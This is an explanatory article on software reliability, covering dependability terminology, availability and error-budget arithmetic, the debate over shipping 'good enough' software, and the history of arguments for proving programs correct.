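# Reliability expectations in software engineering: good enough, fault tolerant or correct

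## What it means for software to be reliable, available, safe or correct

Software reliability is the probability that a program works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. The study of reliability is part of dependability, a wider branch of engineering that also covers how quickly a system recovers from a failure and how much harm the failure does. Both fields start from the fact that almost every large program in use contains defects, yet most of these programs work well enough for people to rely on them.

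In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, Gray (1985) guessed that about one bug per thousand lines of code survives design review, quality assurance and trial use by customers. He worked at Tandem, which made computers for banks and other customers that could not tolerate outages. Tandem shipped some 4 million lines, so by that guess each customer received several thousand bugs. The machines nonetheless ran for years between failures, since a bug does not always cause a failure.

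### From fault to failure

Engineers mostly take their terms for what goes wrong in a system from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. A fault is a defect, such as a bug in the code, and is dormant until something triggers it. An error is the wrong internal state that a triggered fault produces. A failure occurs when the service does something other than what it should, in a way that a user or another system can see.

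A bug in the Boeing 787 went through all these stages, at least in the laboratory. Each of the aircraft's four main engine-driven generators has a control unit whose software contains a counter. In a directive printed in the Federal Register (2015), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned that this counter overflows, or passes the largest number it can store, after 248 days of continuous power. The FAA did not give the counter's size, but it is probably a signed 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second, which would overflow after 2³¹ ticks, or 248.55 days.

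The fault was in the code from the day Boeing delivered the aircraft, but it had no effect for 247 days of continuous power. On day 248 the counter holds a wrong value, which is the error. The control unit then enters a failsafe mode, which is a failure of the unit. For the aircraft, losing one unit is only a fault in a part, and the sequence of fault, error and failure starts again at the level of the whole aircraft. If a crew powered up all four units at the same moment, they also fail together. The aircraft then loses all its alternating current, whatever the phase of flight, and the pilots could lose control.

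Boeing found the problem in testing. As an interim remedy, the FAA had airlines switch the power off at least every 120 days, which it estimated would take an hour and cost $85. Switching off prevents the error but does not remove the fault. Removing it required new control software, which the FAA made compulsory three years later in *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018).

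Many errors never cause a failure. A program may overwrite a wrong value before anything reads it, or a spare part may take over. Avižienis and colleagues add that some of this protection is accidental, since it is hard to build a system without any redundancy.

The chain can also begin before anyone writes code. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, an earlier report by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, describes what happens when the person writing the specification (the statement of what the system must do) leaves out a function. The omission is a fault in the specification, so programmers can implement the specification faithfully and the system will still fail when a user needs the missing function.

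### Four properties that come apart

Software is correct if it meets its specification on every permitted input. A single failure makes it incorrect, and even correct software can behave badly if the specification is flawed. In September 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, with a tailwind, and touched down on its right wheels first. The braking logic blocked reverse thrust until the aircraft's weight had compressed the shock absorbers on both main landing gears, a sensible guard against reverse thrust in the air. The left wheels came down nine seconds and some 750 metres later. Too little runway remained, the aircraft ran into an embankment, and two people died. Speed and standing water contributed to the accident, but the logic worked as its designers had specified, and their specification did not suit that landing.

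Avižienis and colleagues would still count this as a system failure, because they judge failure against what the system is for rather than its written description. They accept that, under this standard, people can dispute whether a failure has occurred.

Reliability is a probability, so it depends on how people use the program as well as on the code. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives the textbook formula for the probability of a dangerous failure on a single request. In a simplified form that covers any failure, it reads

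P(failure) = Σ P(x) · F(x)

where the sum runs over all possible inputs x, P(x) is how often input x turns up in use, and F(x) is 1 if the program fails on x and 0 if it does not. Suppose a payroll program miscalculates the pay of anyone who changes tax code in mid-month and gets everything else right. At a firm where one payslip in a thousand involves such a change, the program fails 0.1% of the time. At an agency where one in twenty does, it fails 5% of the time. The code is identical. In the same way, an airline that cuts the power to its 787s every month will never meet the counter fault.

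A bug count is therefore a weak guide to reliability. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Fixing a hundred of those faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one bug that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and their surroundings. Avižienis and colleagues also describe it as reliability with respect to catastrophic failures only. A radiotherapy machine that gives one patient in a million a lethal dose and treats the rest correctly is 99.9999% reliable per treatment. That would satisfy most software firms, but few hospitals would call the machine safe. Conversely, a railway signal that turns red at the slightest internal fault is safe, even if it delays trains every week.

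Availability is the share of time in which a service is usable, but a service that is running can still return wrong answers. Air Canada's chatbot was running when it gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares, which *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) classifies as a failure of the technical component. New York City's chatbot for businesses was also running when it gave them illegal advice (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026). Avižienis and colleagues define availability as readiness for *correct* service, so by their definition neither chatbot was available at those moments. But a monitor that only checks whether a chatbot replies would have recorded no outage. Failures that raise no alarm, which their taxonomy calls unsignalled, tend to be missing from availability figures.

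### Putting numbers on availability

Two averages determine availability. Mean time between failures (MTBF) is how long a system runs, on average, before it fails. Mean time to repair (MTTR) is how long it then takes to restore service. Gray gives the relation:

Availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

His example is a well-managed transaction system of the 1980s, which failed about once every two weeks and stayed down for 90 minutes. Two weeks is 336 hours, so availability is 336 / 337.5, or 99.6%. Most of the 90 minutes was unrelated to the original fault. The operator needed about eight minutes to notice the problem and save the machine's state for later study, and the operating system and database were back nine minutes after that. Restarting a large network of terminals took most of the next hour, and the users then needed twenty minutes to resume their work.

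Availability can be improved by making failures less frequent or repairs faster, and a proportional change in either has the same effect. Doubling the time between failures to four weeks gives 99.8%, and so does halving the repair time to 45 minutes. If the system could restart in 30 seconds, availability would rise to 99.9975%, but reliability would not improve because the system would still fail 26 times a year.

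Whether that is acceptable depends on the job. If failures arrive at a constant average rate, the probability of running for a time t without one is e^(−t/MTBF). With an MTBF of two weeks, a calculation that must run for a week without interruption has a 61% chance of finishing, however quickly the system restarts. The failures matter little for a web page that users can reload.

Engineers usually state availability targets in "nines". The first two rows below follow Google's *Availability Table*, and the last applies the same arithmetic.

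| Availability | Downtime allowed per year | Per 30-day month |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.65 days | 7.2 hours |
| 99.9% | 8.76 hours | 43.2 minutes |
| 99.999% | 5.26 minutes | 26 seconds |

Five nines of availability allows about five minutes of downtime a year, less than the eight minutes Gray's operator spent before the restart began. Ordinary repair at that level therefore cannot involve a person.

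Availability is harder to calculate for large services, because they are rarely all up or all down. Gray multiplied the fractions, so a system in which 90% of the data is available to 90% of the terminals is 81% available. Google's *Embracing Risk* calls uptime "usually not meaningful" for services that run across the whole world, because some part is nearly always working. Google instead measures the share of requests that succeed.

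### Why a spare works for hardware and may not for software

Hardware components such as discs and power supplies wear out at slightly different rates, so two seldom fail in the same hour and a spare is worth having. Gray considered pairs of discs that hold the same data, each with a mean time between failures of 10,000 hours and a repair time of 24 hours. If the two fail independently, the chance that the second fails while the first is under repair is about 24 in 10,000. Tandem's records supported his estimate. Customers reported 19 failures of a pair over more than 100 million disc-hours.

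Software does not wear out in this sense. Its faults are design faults, and every copy of a program has the same ones. Zhao notes that in an unchanging, deterministic program the same input in the same state triggers the same fault every time. The failure looks random from outside because nobody knows which inputs and states will come up. The 787 had four generator control units where Tandem had two discs, but the extra units gave no protection against the counter fault because all four contained the same counter and could easily start counting at the same time. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, the failure of several redundant parts at once from a shared cause.

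Faults that Avižienis and colleagues call elusive are a partial exception. They depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests, are hard to reproduce even on purpose, and make up most of the faults left in large, well-tested programs. An identical copy or a plain retry often works for them because the state is a little different the second time. Tolerating what they call a solid fault, which a given input reliably triggers, requires a second program of separate design. Some programs also seem to age, accumulating unreleased memory or rounding errors until they slow down or stop, and restarting them fixes this for a while.

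### Trained models

An AI model is software too, but programmers don't write its behaviour directly. They write a training procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the model's outputs fit a body of data. No full specification exists to check the result against, since nobody can list the right reply to every request. Pan and colleagues count the lack of an agreed definition of failure among the main obstacles to reliability work on AI. They also point out that older expert systems had explicit rules that an engineer could inspect, while a modern language model produces a chain of reasoning that may not reflect how it reached its answer. Many systems also pick each word partly at random, so an AI agent (a system in which a model chooses and carries out actions through software tools) may complete a task once and fail the same task the next time. Rabanser and colleagues measure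 this as outcome consistency, the degree to which an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. Small changes in the input can also affect results in ways that a conventional program can rule out. Zhao cites an experiment in which the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, moved by up to 76 percentage points when researchers changed the format of a prompt but kept its meaning. A provider can also replace the model behind a service at any time, and earlier test results then describe a different system. Zhao thinks the old definitions still apply despite these differences and that only the modelling gets harder.

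### Four ways to respond

Engineers hold four broad views on software faults. Some think a firm should ship a program once it is good enough for its users, and that a service may have an error budget, a set amount of failure it can tolerate in order to change faster. Others want programmers to prove mathematically that the code meets its specification. A third group, which developed around machines like Tandem's, expects some faults to remain despite all efforts to remove them, and concentrates on catching errors early and recovering from them. Where a failure can kill, regulators and safety engineers demand a stricter standard than the market would set, and evidence that the system meets it before it goes into use.

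## The case for software that is good enough

Ed Yourdon became known in the 1970s for teaching large organisations to specify and diagram a program in detail before anyone wrote the code. By the mid-1990s he doubted that most customers wanted to pay for that much care. *When good enough software is best* (Yourdon, 1995) describes a sign that could hang in every software firm, telling customers to pick two of fast, cheap and right, though most want all three. Yourdon complained that firms never rationally balance cost, schedule, staffing, features and quality, even when they clearly cannot deliver the best of each.

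Ed Yourdon took the idea of good-enough software further in his book *Rise & Resurrection of the American Programmer*. Managers had long traded development time against features while assuming that a program must be free of bugs before release. As Rosenblatt (1997) explains in *Death March author Ed Yourdon admits he was wrong*, Yourdon treated quality as something they could trade too. He thought competition had let users decide how much quality they wanted, and that buyers of most PC software preferred acceptable quality now to a bulletproof program later. He accepted that a word processor could ship with defects, but held air traffic control systems and nuclear power plants to a higher standard.

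Near-perfect code is expensive. *Good Enough Software* (Venners, 2003) is an interview with Andy Hunt and Dave Thomas, who had written a popular guide to programming. Hunt put the cost of the space shuttle's software at about a thousand dollars per line. At that price, a million-line business system would cost a billion dollars. Thomas would rather let the customer choose between a usable program with rough edges in two months and a polished one in seven years.

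Delaying a release has drawbacks too. Thomas pointed out that software for Florida's polling booths is worthless if it arrives after the election. An early release also shows how people use a program, which they often cannot predict themselves. Hunt described a team that puts all its work into the feature users called most important, then finds that they open it twice a year and use a neglected minor feature six times a day. If that team had spent another year removing bugs before release, much of the effort would have gone into the wrong feature.

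### Bach's conditions

"Good enough" can easily become an excuse for shipping anything, and James Bach, a software tester who had worked at Apple and Borland, tried to give it a stricter meaning, beginning with Bach (1995), *The Challenge of "Good Enough" Software*. Textbooks assumed stable requirements, adequate staff and managers who would pay whatever quality cost. According to Shakil's (2003) seminar summary of the essay, also called *The Challenge of "GOOD ENOUGH" Software*, Bach saw shifting requirements, understaffed teams that were behind schedule, and markets that rewarded whoever arrived first. Such teams ship software with problems whether they admit it or not. Bach wanted them to work out the consequences of each known problem and decide case by case which ones to fix.

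He thought the number of bugs mattered less than the effect of each. The count is also a poor guide because some fault reports don't describe bugs. In a study mentioned on the blog of ACCU, a programmers' association, 42.6% of fault reports were really requests for enhancements, changes to documentation or tidier code.

Bach built a model of the trade-off in 1996 and published a refined account in *Good Enough Quality* (1997). *A Dynamic View of Good Enough*, a page from a 2003 edition of a commercial guide to software development, gives his four conditions, all of which a product must meet:

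1. Its benefits are sufficient.
2. It has no critical problems.
3. Its benefits outweigh its problems by a sufficient margin.
4. In the circumstances, improving it further would do more harm than good.

A photo organiser might be ready to ship apart from two known bugs. One prints dates in the wrong format, and the other deletes the original picture if the disc fills up during editing. The deletion bug violates the second condition, however useful the program is. If the team fixes it but leaves forty small annoyances, the program may still violate the third, because minor problems can add up until they cancel the benefits. The required margin of benefits over problems varies with the product, and a medical device needs a wide one. Under the fourth condition, the team has to count the side effects of more work, such as delay and the chance that a fix breaks something else.

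Bach first used the model to argue that products were *not* good enough, and to win time from managers who wanted to ship. A manager who says that all software has bugs hasn't addressed whether this program has a critical one. The model is weakest on who decides whether a product is good enough. The guide defines value as value "in the opinion of someone who matters", and the people making that decision before a release usually work for the seller.

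### Worse is better

Richard Gabriel came to a similar view after helping to design Common Lisp, a programming language whose makers wanted every part of it to be right. Unix and the C language, which he considered cruder, spread more widely. Gabriel writes in *Is Worse Really Better?* that he first presented the contrast light-heartedly in a 1989 keynote speech.

In *The Rise of Worse is Better*, Gabriel describes two schools of design, which he associates with MIT and Unix. MIT designers do not permit incorrect behaviour and will accept a complicated implementation to give users a simple interface. Unix designers care most about keeping the implementation simple, and hold that it is "slightly better to be simple than correct".

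He illustrates the difference with an operating-system problem. An interrupt arrives while the system is carrying out a long operation for a program. The system has to save the program's state so that it can resume later, but the program's record of its position shows only the instruction it was at, not how much of the operation was complete. The MIT solution was to undo the partial work and return the program to that instruction, so that it would repeat the request on resuming and its programmer wouldn't have to handle the interruption. Unix sometimes returned an error code instead, which made Unix easier to write but required every program to check for the code and try again.

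Gabriel thought Unix won because a simple system is easy to move to new machines and runs on small ones. It offered perhaps 50% to 80% of what people wanted, which was enough for it to spread, and once many people depended on it they had a reason to improve it towards 90%. Designers of "the right thing" spent most of their effort on the last 20% of the features, finished late, and produced a system that ran well only on the most powerful computers.

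Gabriel deliberately caricatured the Unix school, and he insisted that the first version must be basically good. His argument is about which software survives, not which serves its users best. The Unix shortcut left the work of handling interrupts to thousands of application programmers, any of whom could forget to check whether a system call had been interrupted.

In *"Good enough" is good enough!*, a 2013 conference talk, Martelli drew on the same history to advise developers to keep a program simple, launch it early and improve it step by step. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, reported him as saying that developers who do this must also answer bug reports quickly and courteously. He cited some evidence that customers who have had a problem resolved are more satisfied than those who never had one.

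### What more testing buys

The best numerical support for shipping with known bugs is Edward Adams's 1984 study of nine IBM products, which Zhao cites. Adams traced several years of failure reports to their origins. *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) reproduces his results, with the faults grouped by how long an average user would run the product before encountering each one.

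| Average running time before one such fault causes a failure | Share of all faults | Share of failures users see |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The pattern was much the same in all nine products. Suppose a program has 1,000 faults spread as in the table. Dividing the number of faults in each row by that row's running time and adding the results gives 8.44 failures a year, or one about every 43 days. If the programmers fix the 616 rarest faults, the user sees 8.20 failures a year, one every 44 or 45 days, and is unlikely to notice the difference. If they fix only the 14 most troublesome faults, the rate falls to 3.91 a year, one every 93 days.

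The 616 fixes could even leave the user worse off. Together they prevent about one failure every four years, so a single faulty fix that causes failures at the same rate would cancel the gain. According to Cobb and Mills, Adams found that most failures were caused by faults introduced during attempts to fix other failures. He concluded that once a product had been in use for some time, a typical customer would do better to fix most faults only after they cause trouble than to install every available fix in advance.

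The figures also explain why further testing brings diminishing returns. If testers use a program as customers would, the chance of meeting a particular fault within T years of running is 1 − e^(−T/m), where m is the fault's average running time before a failure. A firm can get ten years of running time by using 120 computers for a month. That gives it a 99.8% chance of finding a particular fault from the bottom row of the table, but only a 0.2% chance of finding one from the top row. For an even chance of finding the latter, it would need nearly 3,500 years of running time. The faults that matter most to users therefore tend to turn up early, and later ones cost more to find and are less worth removing.

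Testers can waste effort by treating every part of the code alike. Cobb and Mills calculate from Adams's data that fixing a defect found by testing expected use adds about 21 times as much to the time between failures as fixing one found by trying to cover every path through the program. Boehm and Basili (2001), in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, report that about 0.3% of the defects in nine large IBM products caused about 90% of the downtime.

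### When to leave a bug for later

A firm that ships software with faults expects to repair some of them later, so the case for doing so depends heavily on what late repairs cost. Boehm and Basili report that fixing a problem after delivery often costs 100 times as much as fixing it during requirements and design, but that the ratio is closer to 5 to 1 for small, non-critical systems. Internet delivery has also made distribution cheap. Adams's customers had to install each fix themselves, whereas a firm that runs a website can change its own servers and undo the change if it goes wrong.

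Simple arithmetic shows the effect. Let c be the cost of finding and fixing a fault before release and r the factor by which delay multiplies that cost. Let h be the harm the fault does to users, and p the probability that it ever shows itself. Leaving the fault alone is cheaper when

p × (r·c + h) < c

If the harm is negligible and r is 5, the firm should leave unfixed any fault with less than a 20% chance of showing itself. If r is 100, the threshold drops to 1%. So it is often rational to leave a minor fault in a small program unfixed.

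### Quality that buyers cannot see

A seller may also ship early because customers cannot tell how good the software is. In Shakil's summary, Bach held that clients can never know a product's quality and form an impression from their skill, their past experience and the way they happen to use it. The best possible quality is very expensive, and clients may not notice how it differs from pretty good quality.

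The economist George Akerlof described what happens when buyers cannot judge quality in a 1970 paper on used cars. Suppose a careful software firm spends $30 more per copy than its careless rival, and the result is worth $60 more to each buyer. Buyers who cannot see the difference will offer both firms the same price, so the careful firm earns $30 less on every sale. It will have to cut back on care or leave the market, even though buyers would have paid the extra $30 if they could have seen what it bought. Reviews, trial periods and reputation reduce the problem, but they do little for faults that take years to appear.

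This weakens part of Yourdon's argument. He took the success of imperfect PC software as a sign that users had chosen that level of quality, but people can choose only between differences they can see, such as features, price and release dates. The sales of a buggy word processor show that buyers found it worth having, but not whether they would have paid ten dollars more for one that lost fewer documents. Thomas's offer of two months or seven years avoids this problem because he tells the customer what each choice involves, but buyers of packaged software seldom get such an offer.

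### The error budget

"Good enough" is hard to apply under a deadline unless someone has defined it beforehand. *Good Enough*, a post on a Microsoft staff blog, recommends deciding at the start of a project which bugs the team must fix and which can wait, before anyone has grown attached to a feature. On the writer's team, no developer could work on new code while assigned a high-priority bug.

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, set a numerical limit on acceptable failure. They first choose a service level objective, which is a target for a measured property of the service over a set period, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over 30 days. The error budget is one minus the target, or 0.1% here, so a service that receives 10 million requests in that time may fail 10,000 of them. If traffic is steady, this budget allows 43.2 minutes of complete outage. A faulty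 release that breaks one request in five for an hour uses the equivalent of 12 minutes, or about 28% of the budget.

Google's *Embracing Risk* sets out how the budget governs releases. Product managers choose an uptime target, and a monitoring system measures the service's actual uptime. Developers may release new versions as long as some budget remains. Once they have used it up, releases stop for a time, and the engineers work on testing and on making the service more resilient. Teams can also slow releases or reverse recent ones when the budget runs low. Google wants everyone to share responsibility for keeping the service up, so network and data-centre outages also count against the budget, although the developers did not cause them.

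The scheme settles a long-standing dispute between developers and operations staff over how often to release software. Companies tend to judge developers on how fast they ship and operations staff on how rarely the service breaks, so developers push for more releases than operations staff want. With a shared budget, developers who want frequent releases have their own reason to test carefully, since a bad release may prevent the next one.

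Google gives two reasons for not aiming at 100% reliability. Users reach a service through phones and networks that also fail, and someone whose phone works 99% of the time cannot tell a service with 99.99% reliability from one with 99.999%. Each further increase in reliability is also expensive, and may cost a hundred times as much as the one before. In Google's example, a company considers raising the reliability of a service from 99.9% to 99.99%. The service has revenue of $1 million, so the extra 0.09% of requests that would succeed are worth $900, and the company should not spend more than that on the improvement.

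Google has even treated excess reliability as a problem. Chubby, an internal service that other Google systems use to coordinate their work, failed so rarely that teams built on it as if it never would. In any quarter when real failures had not reduced Chubby's availability to its target, its engineers deliberately took it offline, which exposed those dependencies early.

### Whether quality costs extra

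The arguments so far assume that higher quality takes more time or money, which critics deny. Shore says in *AoAD2 Practice* that a team doesn't have to choose between cheap, fast and good if it builds quality in from the beginning. InformIT's *Exposing the Fallacy of "Good Enough" Software* dismisses the case for shipping with bugs as pseudo-economics.

Capers Jones, who spent decades collecting data on software projects, argued that supporters of "good enough" misread the evidence. He said that removing defects early can save both time and money, so a firm that neglects this work to meet a deadline may finish later and spend more. In *Software Defect Origins and Removal Methods*, Jones calls finding and fixing bugs the largest single expense in the history of software. He estimates that it accounts for almost half of all spending on a system of about 10,000 function points (a measure of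 how much a program does) over a life of 25 years. He adds that most companies do not measure these costs, which would explain how a firm could believe it was saving money.

Some of the most favourable evidence comes from Cleanroom, a method developed at IBM in which programmers check their code by mathematical argument and a separate team runs it. *Cleanroom Software Engineering* (Mills, Dyer and Linger, 1987) describes three projects of 35,000 to 45,000 lines. The teams found more than 90% of the defects before the code first ran, compared with the usual 60%, and were at least as productive as ordinary teams. In another early project, programmers corrected the mathematically checked parts in about a fifth of the time they needed for the rest. However, the people reporting these results had helped to invent the method, and teams that volunteer to use it may already be better than average.

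Boehm and Basili draw on a broader base of 161 projects. After adjusting for 22 other factors, they found that highly dependable software cost about 50% more per instruction to develop but less to maintain. Undependable software cost about 50% more per instruction to maintain than to develop, while dependable software cost about 15% less. If the undependable version costs 1 unit to develop, it costs 1.5 to maintain, while the dependable version costs about 1.5 to develop and 1.3 to maintain. Boehm and Basili weight development at 30% and maintenance at 70%, which gives nearly equal totals of about 1.35 and 1.37.

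That sum leaves out the harm failures cause. For a commercial billing system, where defects lead to lost sales, wasted staff time and lawsuits, they estimate that the low-dependability version would cost about three times as much to own. On these figures, Jones is right about software that people will use for years, and Yourdon is right about short-lived programs with little at stake.

Bach's reply is in his fourth condition, that a product is good enough only when further improvement would do more harm than good. If removing defects early would save time and money, a team that skips it fails this test. Bach also told teams to build in stages and to integrate early and often, which exposes many faults while they are easy to fix.

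Jones and Adams were also largely concerned with different decisions. Jones's savings come from how a team works in its first months. By the week before release it is too late to change that, and the team has to decide what to do about the bugs it has. Adams's figures are the better guide to that decision, and they support fixing the frequent or harmful faults and leaving many of the others.

### Where the case weakens

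Ordinary experience supports the case for "good enough" for many kinds of software. Even Tony Hoare, a pioneer of mathematical proof for programs, asked in a 1996 paper how software had become so reliable without such proofs. Web pages, word processors and most business systems fail often enough that their makers can measure the failure rate, and users can usually reload the page or repeat the task.

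Adams's table gives every failure the same weight, however much damage it does, but the harm h can outweigh every other term in the inequality above. If a fault costs $10,000 to remove before release and would do $10 million of damage, leaving it makes sense only if the chance of it causing a failure is below about 0.1%. A vendor may calculate differently, since software licences commonly disclaim liability and the customer then bears most of h.

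A fault that causes one failure in 5,000 years of running is rare for any one user, but across a vendor's 10,000 customers it will cause about two failures a year. Two frozen screens a year hardly matter, but if the fault makes an infusion pump deliver a fatal dose, it kills about two people a year. The 616 rare faults that seemed pointless to fix may include several like that.

It is also hard to show that a failure is rare enough. When a system has run n times without failing, a standard statistical rule puts its failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Google therefore needs only 3,000 requests without a failure to show that a service fails less than once in a thousand requests, and a large service receives that many in moments. Showing with the same confidence that a machine fails less than once in a million hours would take 3 million hours, or 342 years, of running without a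 failure. Running a thousand machines would cut the wait to about four months, but if a failure could be fatal, the test would put people at risk.

The error budget has similar limitations. It counts a request that fails to load a picture the same as one that permanently deletes it, although pausing releases cannot restore a deleted picture. It also does not count wrong answers that trigger no alert, such as the Air Canada chatbot's.

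Attackers also upset the calculation, because Adams measured how often people ran into faults by accident. An attacker looks for a rare fault on purpose and can then trigger it on every machine within reach, so a 5,000-year fault may cause thousands of failures in a day. In January 2002 Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to put security ahead of new features. Two weeks later Yourdon, who had done much to promote good-enough software, published *Microsoft Discovers that "Good Enough" Isn't Good Enough* (2002).

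## The case for proving software correct

The case for good-enough software relies on testing to find the faults that matter. In *The Humble Programmer*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1972) argued that testing can reveal bugs but is "hopelessly inadequate" for showing that they are absent. He held that only a convincing proof of correctness could significantly raise confidence in a program.

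Arithmetic supports Dijkstra's claim that testing cannot show the absence of bugs. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests per second would take 585 years. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that Dijkstra allowed exceptions. If a function has only a few possible inputs, trying every one amounts to a proof.

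He wanted programmers to ask first what a convincing proof would look like and then write code to fit it, rather than finish a program and then struggle to prove it correct. He expected this to save money, because programmers would no longer spend their time removing their own bugs. He forecast that well before the end of the 1970s, programmers would build what were then the most demanding systems with a few percent of the labour, and that these systems would be virtually free of bugs.

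Hoare had made a similar economic case in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* in 1969. He argued that testing often took more than half of a project's time, and that an undetected error could cause the loss of a spacecraft or an aeroplane. He was more cautious than Dijkstra about timing, and thought that proofs would not become common until much more powerful techniques existed.

### Proving three lines of code

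Hoare wrote a claim about a program as P {Q} R. If P is true before program Q runs, then R is true when it finishes. P is the precondition and R the postcondition, and together they form a specification. His worked example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, leaving a quotient q and a remainder r:

```
r := x; q := 0
while y ≤ r do
    r := r − y; q := q + 1
```

The sign := assigns the value on its right to the variable on its left. To divide x = 17 by y = 5, the program repeatedly subtracts 5 from r, taking it from 17 to 12, 7 and 2, while q counts the subtractions up to 3. The precondition is that x and y are whole numbers, zero or greater. The postcondition is that x = r + y × q and r < y.

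The proof needs an invariant, a statement that stays true however often the loop repeats, which here is x = r + y × q. It holds when the loop begins, because r equals x and q is zero. If it holds at the start of a pass, it also holds at the end. The pass replaces r with r − y and q with q + 1, so the right-hand side becomes (r − y) + y × (q + 1), which simplifies to r + y × q. The invariant therefore holds after every pass. When the loop stops, the test y ≤ r must have failed, so r is less than y. Together with the invariant, this establishes the whole postcondition for every permitted x and y, without running the program.

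But if y is zero, each pass subtracts nothing and the loop never stops. Hoare acknowledged that his rules establish only what is true *if* the program finishes. To prove that it finishes, the programmer must require y to be at least 1. Then r falls by at least 1 on each pass and cannot go below zero, so the loop has to end.

Proofs about computer arithmetic must account for the largest number a machine can represent. Hoare gave separate axioms for machines that stop when a result exceeds that number, return the maximum instead, or wrap round. A proof that the Boeing 787's generator counter always increases would hold if whole numbers were unlimited, but it would fail for the actual counter, which can overflow.

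### The objections of 1979 and 1988

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, denied that proofs of correctness could do for software what proofs do for mathematics. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, retell it in their own terms and use the result elsewhere. Mistakes can survive even this scrutiny, as when Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours suffice for any map stood for eleven years before someone found the flaw. They argued that nobody would willingly read a 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program, so its mistakes would go unnoticed.

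The article drew ten pages of letters and replies. Pomerantz and Glazer (1979), in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, were delighted. Pomerantz, a manager of business computing, said he now knew why he shouldn't look for proofs of his firm's programs. W. D. Maurer, who taught verification at George Washington University, replied in the same pages that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces either. He argued that programmers trust the compiler and could learn to trust a program that checks proofs. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, agreed that proving is a social activity but saw no conflict between that and formal verification.

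De Millo and colleagues had a harder objection about specifications. A program's requirements begin as people's informal wishes, and no formal proof can show that someone has translated a wish correctly. Real requirements are also long and peculiar. The French national railway's payroll, for example, involved more than 3,000 pay rates. Maurer conceded that proof couldn't check the translation of wishes, and expected verified programs to keep doing foolish things that nobody had forbidden, such as sending out a cheque for $0.00. Another correspondent, Richard Hill, cited a survey in which 69 data-processing departments spent 40% of their maintenance time on enhancements for users and only 17% on emergency fixes and routine debugging, which is mainly where proof would have helped.

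The two sides also disagreed about whether proofs could work for large programs. Dijkstra wrote in *Formal Techniques and Sizeable Programs* that practical methods existed for proving many small programs. De Millo and colleagues doubted that a billing system was just many small programs joined together, because user interfaces and error messages made up more than half of the code and changing one line could break the whole system. Maurer answered that a proved subroutine stays proved when code elsewhere changes. But he estimated that proving a two-page program that writes cheques would cost about $10,000, and admitted that this was not cost-effective.

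De Millo and colleagues also feared that belief in a proof would make failures worse, which they called the *Titanic* effect. The designers of Euclid, a language intended for verified programs, had left out special provisions for handling run-time errors because verified programs should not have such errors.

In his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Lamport compared an unverified program to a conjecture, which a journal should publish only if it is exceptionally interesting. De Millo and colleagues, whose article he was criticizing, replied by asking for objective evidence that verification worked as well as even casual testing. Nobody had such evidence at the time. Lamport later complained that their article had contrasted sensible engineers who ignored verification with its most naive advocates, though he granted that there were quite a few such advocates.

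The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that logic can settle what follows from an algorithm, which is abstract, but only experience can show how a physical machine running a program will behave. Ten computer scientists wrote to the journal in protest, arguing that he had attacked a claim that people in the field did not make. Hoare had already acknowledged the physical limit in 1969, when he wrote that a proof of the program, its compiler and the hardware would leave confidence "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". Fetzer was right that every proof about a real system rests on assumptions about the world, as does an engineer's calculation of the load on a bridge. In both cases, this is a reason to list the assumptions and test them.

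### How software got so reliable without proof

Almost all the software in use by the mid-1990s had never been proved correct, yet it worked far better than Dijkstra's argument would suggest. Hoare (1996), in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, asked why. Twenty years earlier it had seemed reasonable to expect that unreliable components would limit the size of programs, but telephone exchanges were now running tens of millions of lines of code and taking thousands of updates a year. Hoare conceded that the problem of correctness had proved "far less serious than predicted". He cited MacKenzie's analysis of several thousand deaths attributed to dependence on computers. Software errors explained only ten or so, and most of those resulted from wrong radiation doses in cancer treatment.

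He gave much of the credit to management. Firms had learned to have experienced engineers review each stage of a project, beginning with the requirements, before the next could start. Designers took more care over decisions they had to defend in front of colleagues.

Hoare thought testing had also done more than Dijkstra allowed, because a good test checks the methods that produced the code. A factory that finds a defective part looks for the cause on the production line. Similarly, a team whose program passes severe tests at the first attempt probably has sound habits, which also benefit the untested parts of its code.

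Fixing errors found in use accounted for more of the improvement. Hoare compared bugs to two populations of mosquitoes, one that bites at once and one that hardly ever bites. Customers use even general-purpose programs in much the same ways, so swatting the first kind makes life comfortable, although there are far more of the second. He supposed that a mature system yields 100 new errors a year, each so rare that it would not recur for 5,000 years. Such a system must contain about half a million errors. If programmers fixed every one they found, they would need a thousand years to cut the error rate by 20%. Like Adams, Hoare concluded that such errors are best left alone.

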